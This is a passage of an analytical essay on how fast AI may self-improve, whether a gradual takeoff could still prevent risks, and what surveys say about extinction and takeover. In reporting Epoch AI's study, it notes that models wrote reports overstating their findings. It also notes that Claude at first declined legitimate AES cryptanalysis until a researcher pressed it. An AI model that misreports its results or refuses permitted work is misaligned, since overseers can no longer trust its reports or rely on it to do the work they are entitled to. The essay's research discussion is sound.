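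The measurement may also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the scores. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the shape of the graph.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it didn't have the same flat stretch. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. So catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's acceleration, but perhaps not all of it.

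### Acceleration in what AI can do

Loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. This effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

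Indexes like this one combine many tests into a single score. Techkoll reports that neither the research group Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance when they reason step by step before answering. If so, progress in that skill could raise test scores during years when the loss stayed flat, and a slowdown in it could hide the effect of better pretraining.

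The indexes do show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI found that three of four measures began rising roughly two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no change. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The speedup may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that companies trained their models to do.

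In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, when many people credited AI help with research. But coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, and the two speedups look alike. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

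Each company's line was roughly straight both before and after its break. Hyperbolic growth would produce a line that kept getting steeper, as each speedup led to the next. One doubling of the slope is good evidence that AI is improving faster than before, but rather poor evidence for the strong singularity hypothesis, which requires the acceleration to continue through several orders of magnitude.

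The shape of a trend in AI progress depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when AI can complete it half the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 can look like as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the first step is much easier. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the difficulty of the tasks an AI could complete rose at a constant rate, its time horizon would therefore grow quickly through that range, and then its progress would appear to slow down.

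The trend's doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

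### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relied on Anthropic's own models to rate Claude's contribution, and people outside the company cannot easily check what counted as "led."

Suppose the figure is right, and that the 26 percent used to take 26 percent of the researchers' time. If Claude now did that part instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

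Counts of code suggest much more. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that the amount of code a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's securities filing, which put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level.

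Eight times as much code speeds up research by an amount that depends on how easily code can substitute for the rest of the work. In a July 2026 item in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers became more than twice as productive. A simple calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. If coding starts out as a third of research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times as much coding doubles output, and 45 times as much raises it 3.6-fold. If the elasticity is one half, the same increases raise output only 1.41-fold and 1.48-fold, and no amount of code could raise it by more than half.

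OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents used by the company's researchers were putting in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half of them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power too.

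Anthropic tests engineering skill by giving each model code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster. BeInCrypto reports that the average speedup rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Judgment has improved more slowly. When models were shown research sessions just before a person took a wrong turn, a recent model proposed a better next step than the person's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for an earlier model. The test only included moments when the person went wrong, so the result doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than researchers in general.

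### The returns to AI research

Whether this help leads to an explosion depends on the returns to research. Economists often express these returns as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 in their model of a software intelligence explosion, with a median of 1.2. The median implies that progress would accelerate, but a large part of the range implies that it would slow down. For comparison, Moore's law had five doublings for each doubling of effort, which would be an r of about 5.

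The range is wide because measuring r requires knowing both how much software improved and how much effort went into it. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides evidence on the improvement. Patel and Han trained small models on many combinations of each year's best public training methods and each year's best public data from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years.

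A 44-fold gain would imply an r of about 1.6 if research effort had grown tenfold over those years, or about 0.8 if it had grown a hundredfold. Researchers are hard to count because much of the public progress came from people at universities and small companies, some of whom worked on several things at once.

Companies hired researchers and bought chips during the same years, so it is also difficult to separate the effects of the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can replace computing power. The data support two versions of their model with different answers. In one, researchers can replace computing power. The other takes account of how large experiments have to be to stay relevant to the best models, and it finds that the two are complements,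 so adding one without the other achieves little.

If most of the gains come from data, as Patel and Han's result suggests, software progress could stall once people have finished cleaning up internet data, unless synthetic data can take its place. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect a stall, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained. They also credit Ryan Greenblatt with noticing that better data is the sort of improvement automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI could filter a collection of text in a thousand ways, train a small model on each version, and keep the best version.

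### Three tests of AI as a researcher

Company records mix the contributions of people and AI. Three tests from the second half of 2026 examined what AI can do when it takes over a particular part of the research, and their results seem to conflict.

The most favorable result is about choosing experiments. A researcher whose model won't learn has to decide what to try first, such as new data, a smaller network or a different training schedule, and each wrong guess uses up computer time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 experts. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everything, so programming skill made no difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. The efficiency of the best models had been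 doubling about every three months since December 2025.

If compute for experiments is what limits research, a researcher who learns as much from 43 hours of computing as an expert does from 100 has the same effect as more than doubling the supply of chips. The trend can't be extrapolated very far, though. Another year of doubling every three months would make AI about 37 times as efficient as the best experts, but some questions can't be answered with less than one full experiment.

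Epoch AI's October 2026 study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

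In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used two research questions whose answers nobody had published, so the agents could not recall them from memory. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both.

Newer models may explain some of the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, and the models that failed Epoch AI's test were older than Opus 5.5. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model from six months earlier would have scored around 0.6 on TasteVal's scale, well below the best human attempts.

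The tests also set very different standards. TasteVal compared AI with experts who had agreed to spend some time on an unfamiliar task. Epoch AI compared it with a method that people considered worth adopting, one of the few good ideas among a great many bad ones. Most human researchers would also fail to match their field's latest success on a budget of a few thousand dollars, but that is still the right standard for an AI that is supposed to replace the whole field.

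But I doubt that newer models and tougher standards explain everything, and here the three designs are informative.

The tasks differed in how easily an AI could tell whether it was succeeding. TasteVal supplied the question, and the AI could see whether each experiment brought it closer to an answer. Epoch AI's task also had a score, but small changes to familiar methods hardly affected it, so the models had to try unfamiliar ones. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, there was no score until experts read the finished work.

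In the near future, AI's weakness at invention may slow AI research less than one would think. If Patel and Han are right, most past efficiency gains came from improvements to data, and an AI that chooses experiments well could make many more such improvements without brilliant ideas. The weakness would matter more for growth sustained through several orders of magnitude, which would probably exhaust the improvements that trial and error can find.

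### Proofs of famous conjectures

In mathematics, AI has already gone beyond what the best people had managed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

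Computer scientists had a similar surprise in October. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI's AI proved, also in Lean, that this can be done in less than exponential time, which most experts had assumed was impossible (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reported that one of its models had found the core of a faster-than-exponential method with no human input.

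These results count against the idea that AI can't far surpass the people whose writing it learned from. People still led most AI research at the time, at least at Anthropic. So AI became superhuman in one field before it had taken over its own improvement, as one would expect from Chalmers's extendible methods. But this didn't take decades, so the proofs aren't an example of the gradual route either.

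A third result, described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), is an AI-generated proof of a real limit on how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied. For tables with n rows and n columns, people had found methods whose work grows as n to the power of about 2.37, and many expected the exponent to reach 2. The AI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and proved that nobody, however intelligent, will ever find one with a smaller exponent. Experts had believed in a limit for 3-SAT that didn't exist and hoped for a speed in matrix multiplication that is impossible, so human opinion about how far intelligence can go in other fields may be wrong in either direction.

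Mathematics is an unusually favorable field for AI because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check proofs. A model can therefore practice on millions of problems and learn from each success without waiting for a person. The checker also rejects incorrect proofs, whereas in Epoch AI's test, models could overstate their results without being caught until a person read them.

Some work that would help prevent disasters has the same advantages. An AI could prove that the software controlling a power plant has no flaws of a certain kind, or that an AI enforcing a treaty runs exactly the code that both sides inspected. Predicting how an unfamiliar pathogen will spread shares these advantages much less, because someone has to collect the data. No computer can certify that a leader like Stalin would sign a given treaty. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no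 existing program can check whether an AI's goals match those of people.

AI research is somewhere in between. Like proofs, training runs can be scored, but each run takes time and money, and researchers can't tell from a score which questions are worth asking. The results of the three tests roughly fit this pattern, ranging from success at choosing experiments to failure at open-ended research.

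### What the measurements can show about speed

The data make a takeoff lasting decades look less likely than it did when Thorstad wrote, at least if nobody deliberately slows AI down. AI is improving quickly on nearly every measure, does a growing share of AI research, and now outperforms recruited experts at one part of that research that skeptics expected to remain a bottleneck. Several forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier because of evidence like this.

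These measurements can't yet show that progress will keep accelerating. OpenAI's steep fall in loss had lasted only about nine months by November 2026, and strong, break-even and weak returns can look much the same for the first two years. Better evidence would be a slope that kept getting steeper over several generations of models, at more than one company, and by more than growth in staff and computing power could explain. If the slope settled at its new value, as it seems to have done after the speedups of 2024 and 2025, that would suggest a series of separate improvements.

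None of these measurements could show whether preventing most risks requires a fast explosion, however long they continued. A model with a loss of 0.70 predicts code equally well whether OpenAI reaches that level in 2027 or 2067. To learn whether the extra forty years would make it worse at preventing risks, researchers would have to compare worlds in which AI reached the same level at different speeds. There is only one world to observe, and in it capability and speed have risen together. In addition, the tests measure coding, mathematics and research, not whether an AI has prevented any risks.

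The data are most relevant to whether one company can stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's speedup in 2024 put it ahead of the other companies for a while, but according to nostalgebraist, a later speedup at Anthropic let it catch up and take the lead. So a company that doubled its rate of progress kept its advantage for less than two years. This fits the view that only a much faster takeoff would let one actor dominate the world. But data on AI progress can't show whether protecting the world requires a dominant actor.

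## Cases in which AI has prevented or created dangers

To prevent most future risks, an AI would have to foresee dangers, detect them and respond in time. Existing AI has a short record at all three. The record is biased, because AI companies publicize the flaws their models find while attackers keep the ones they find secret. None of the dangers in it could have ended civilization, and a far stronger AI might do things that we can't predict from current systems. But the cases show how much of the protection came from the AI's ability and how much from the people and institutions around it.

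### The HAWK signature scheme

A browser uses a digital signature to check that a bank's website is genuine. A large quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for new schemes that would resist such an attack. HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round, in May 2026. It was fast, and its signatures were only 555 bytes.

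HAWK disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. An attacker has to recognize that the disguised lattice and the original are the same shape. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice until Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, found one.

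According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

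The attack roughly halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though the larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore their strength but remove most of the reason for choosing HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to a timeline in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* by the cryptographer Saarinen (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal.

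This was a gain for defense, since nobody had deployed HAWK yet. People disagree about how much credit belongs to AI. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks came very close. A human also reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. Cong Ling, whose team had been working on its own attacks, wrote to other cryptographers that AI had "beaten humans at cryptanalysis". According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which is impressive but not yet superintelligent.

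These views are compatible if Claude did what a good team of specialists would have done somewhat later. Being early didn't matter much here, because a person who found the flaw later in the contest would still have found it before anyone relied on HAWK. Much of the protection came from the contest itself, which invited anyone to attack each scheme before any bank used it. In an earlier NIST contest, the same process worked without AI's help, when researchers found that one candidate, SIKE, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Most inventions are never tested this way, which is partly why Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is worrying.

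AI also helped to dispel a false alarm about HAWK. On June 25, Ling and three colleagues published an attack that, if it worked, would have been far worse than Claude's, because larger keys would have given little protection against it. They relied on four unproven assumptions and didn't claim to have broken the scheme. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts using AI models to help him implement the attack on toy versions of HAWK. One step of the attack has to pick the right class out of many, and when he doubled the size of the toy version, the number of classes grew about 360-fold, much faster than the attack could tolerate. He published this result ten days after the original paper. An AI that protected the world would also need to refute false warnings, or people would waste money and patience on dangers that weren't real.

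Some warnings are much harder to check. Anthropic also used Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to keep urging it on. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack is still far too slow to carry out, so they could not confirm it as they could the HAWK attack, by running it and seeing whether it recovered a key.

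Warnings about existential risks would usually be more like the AES result, since if an AI predicts that an experiment will destroy the world, nobody can run the experiment to check. People would have to judge the AI's reasoning or trust its track record. A more intelligent AI might be better at explaining its warnings, but it might also give warnings that nobody can understand.

### The flaws in PHP

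In October 2026, defenders faced two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a server without logging in.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws in the programming language PHP that were more than a decade old. Researchers had noticed them in 2024 but didn't fix them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built attacks that worked. The team then told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language.

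People found the PHP2Shell bugs two years before AI helped show that they were dangerous. OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), therefore gives AI a little too much credit. Some attackers also learned of the flaws soon afterward. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17, four days before the public fix. Whittaker thinks that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

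Publishing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The researchers and the foundation therefore spent months getting the fix to the largest web hosts before they published it on October 21. Accounts differ on how well they kept the secret. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames leaks for turning a routine update into an emergency. The company Chainguard shipped the fixes early, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing. Whittaker nevertheless judges that the secret largely held, and a leak would have done less harm once the biggest hosts had the fix.

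On the day of the release, many organizations, including government agencies and news outlets, took their sites offline as a precaution. Attackers tried hard, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, reported that they had only limited success in the first days. A week later, however, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

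By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. This is hard to answer because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen. If an AI prevented existential risks, voters would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the better the AI worked, the less evidence they would have that they needed it.

On balance, defense narrowly came out ahead in the PHP case. It needed a head start of several months, people willing to keep a secret, and some luck, but not superhuman ability. Whittaker points out that the flaws were difficult to exploit, which probably held back most attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that AI may also help attackers by making unpatched servers easier to target.

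The main shortage was of people. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member, and bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same. Anthropic describes a similar problem across computer security, where AI models find bugs faster than people can confirm and repair them. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP. A far more intelligent AI could write better fixes, but it couldn't install them on other people's computers unless the owners agreed or it broke in. A superintelligence trying to prevent risks worldwide would face the same problem on a larger scale.

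Saarinen is optimistic about the long run because AI can't find bugs that aren't there. If programmers repair old flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually have little left to find. Until then, a fast intelligence explosion would make software harder to protect than gradual progress would. Suppose volunteers can repair ten serious flaws a month, and their software contains 600. If gradually improving AI reveals the flaws over ten years, five appear each month and the volunteers keep up. If a sudden advance reveals all of them within one year, 480 are still open at the end of that year. AI could also speed up the repairs, but owners would still have to install them.

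### Forecasting storms and world events

Claude and the PHP researchers found flaws that already existed. Foresight also includes predicting events that haven't happened, and AI's clearest successes at this are in weather forecasting. Eric Berger reported in Ars Technica in November 2025 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model, in its first hurricane season, predicted where Atlantic storms would be five days later with an average error of about 165 nautical miles. The US government's main global weather model had an average error of about 360 nautical miles.

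AI hurricane forecasting helps defenders without equally helping attackers, because hurricanes don't adapt to forecasts. It also didn't require general superintelligence. The model is good at one task, which it could learn from data on decades of storms, and each new storm tests it within days. The benefit still depends on institutions issuing warnings and people evacuating.

World events are harder to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorized the answers. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional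 record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best AI model. It estimated that if the trend in AI scores continued, AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

AI that matches superforecasters would be useful to governments, but Brier scores are almost no help in judging its skill at predicting rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. If it doesn't happen, their scores differ by about a millionth. Yet the difference between those probabilities matters enormously to humanity's chances of surviving for a million years. It would take many centuries to tell from the scores which forecaster was right, and relying on the worse one might prove fatal before then.

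An AI could earn trust by correctly predicting near-term events, such as whether a laboratory will have an accident or a ceasefire will hold. Gradual development would give it time to build a track record, as treaty inspectors do, although the record of weaker versions might not apply to stronger ones.

### Biological threats

In biology, it is harder to compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders, because most of the evidence comes from tests rather than incidents. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. This knowledge could help both vaccine researchers and people who want to spread dangerous viruses.

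An AI model's knowledge of biology doesn't necessarily enable novices to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much later models help, and it included no trained biologists.

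Defenders have had at least one clear success. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to screen for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. Before publishing, the researchers privately told the software's makers and helped them improve it. The improved versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

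As with PHP, researchers found the weakness first and had time to repair it. They needed cooperation more than superhuman ability. The screening protects people only if DNA companies use it. Nielsen's worry that dangerous knowledge will spread whatever the AI companies do applies most strongly here, because one supplier that doesn't screen its orders could be enough. Shulman's air filters would help even then, since they don't depend on anyone recognizing the sequence.

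The remaining 3 percent shows why success in computer security may not carry over to existential risks. Defenders can do well overall despite occasional losses if a company can restore its hacked website from a backup, but nobody can restore a civilization. If defenders had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of a hundred separate attempts to cause extinction, they would have only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 99 percent, they would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. Defenders could get closer to that rate by making their AI more capable or by combining several imperfect defenses, as long as the same attack didn't defeat them all. Three independent defenses that each stopped 96 percent of attempts would be enough.

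## What surveys and forecasters say

Existing AI is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could prevent, so one might ask AI researchers and skilled forecasters. They have answered many questions about when superintelligence will arrive, how quickly it will develop, and whether it will kill everyone, but hardly anyone has asked them whether a superintelligence that took decades to develop could keep people safe.

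### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. One question was how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level. The median answer was 10 percent. Thorstad cites this figure to support his remark that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. But a median of 10 percent doesn't show how many researchers endorse the hypothesis. AI could also be vastly better than humans at every profession without being orders of magnitude more intelligent.

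That survey is now mostly of historical interest. The newest published wave is from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those contacted. In July 2025, Grace said in a comment on AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that results from a 2024 wave should be out soon.

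The questions about an explosion start from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median probabilities from 2023.

| What would follow high-level machine intelligence | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

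The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60 percent figure was 50 percent. So the typical researcher thinks something like superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI, but not within two years. This is the best survey evidence that a superintelligence doesn't need a very fast takeoff. It is weaker evidence for a gradual route, because a five-year takeoff and a twenty-five-year one would both count as "within 30 years". A question about ten years would have helped distinguish between them.

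Grace and colleagues also asked about an argument for an explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher gave an "even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. That answer can be consistent with the much lower figure of 10 percent, because people can accept that something could happen without expecting it. The argument is about the pace of technology in general, so it is closer to the weak singularity hypothesis than to the strong one.

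Only one question connected the speed of AI progress with outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them may overstate how much researchers have changed their minds. Someone who prefers slower progress may also only want more time for safety research, and have no opinion about what a superintelligence could later prevent.

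For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Seventeen of the 25 worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would pull away from everyone else, which is Bostrom's route to a singleton. The interviewers asked about AI's risks and how to govern them, but not about dangers that AI might remove.

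### Forecasts of extinction

Surveys and forecasting tournaments have included direct questions about extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 percent chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts forecast the risk of extinction from AI and other causes, then tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the total chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, including 0.38 percent from AI, 0.07 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens. Experts put the total at 6 percent, and specialists in each subject gave 3 percent for AI, 0.55 percent for nuclear war and 1 percent for engineered pathogens. The two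 groups' forecasts barely converged after months of debate.

These forecasts already include whatever protection people expect from AI, but nobody can tell how much. Suppose one expert thinks that, without protection from AI, engineered pathogens would have a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and gives even odds that AI will remove the danger in time. Another thinks the chance is 1 percent and that AI will make no difference. Both would answer 1 percent, though they disagree about whether AI can prevent the risk. The forecasts also stop at 2100, and longtermists care mostly about the centuries after that.

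Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. Its examples of such outcomes were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single hurricane can cause.

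### The forecasts and warnings of 2026

Forecasts for AI became much more dramatic in late 2026, at least among the people who follow it most closely. In April and May, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) still expected a fairly long wait for artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as affordable AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came at all.

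The panel also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance to level 10, perhaps the closest outcome in these surveys to a break in human history.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, now expects much faster AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Sentinel, another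 forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

Paul Christiano's warnings also became more specific. In September, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". These warnings are consistent with his earlier case for a slow takeoff, because a takeoff he calls slow can take just a few years.

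*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Like Williams's estimate, two from the AI Futures Project that appear in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) are conditional on speed. The project put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies went at full speed, taking 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that dominates top experts. It put the chance at 40 percent if companies first had to make a convincing case that their systems were safe. The paper treats this requirement as a 12-month pause, so on these figures one extra year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points.

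That is a strong claim about the value of time, but a takeoff of two and a half years is still fast. The estimates, like Christiano's warning, are about whether people will survive the arrival of superintelligence, not how safe they would be afterward. If these forecasters are right, a gradual route is unlikely unless governments or companies impose one, but a superintelligence that did arrive gradually might still be able to prevent most risks.

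### How much the answers depend on the question

Small changes in wording can have enormous effects. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a year, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. When they named a year and asked for a probability, the answers implied 34 years. Researchers also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. Even after people have answered, the dates depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers and combine them, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

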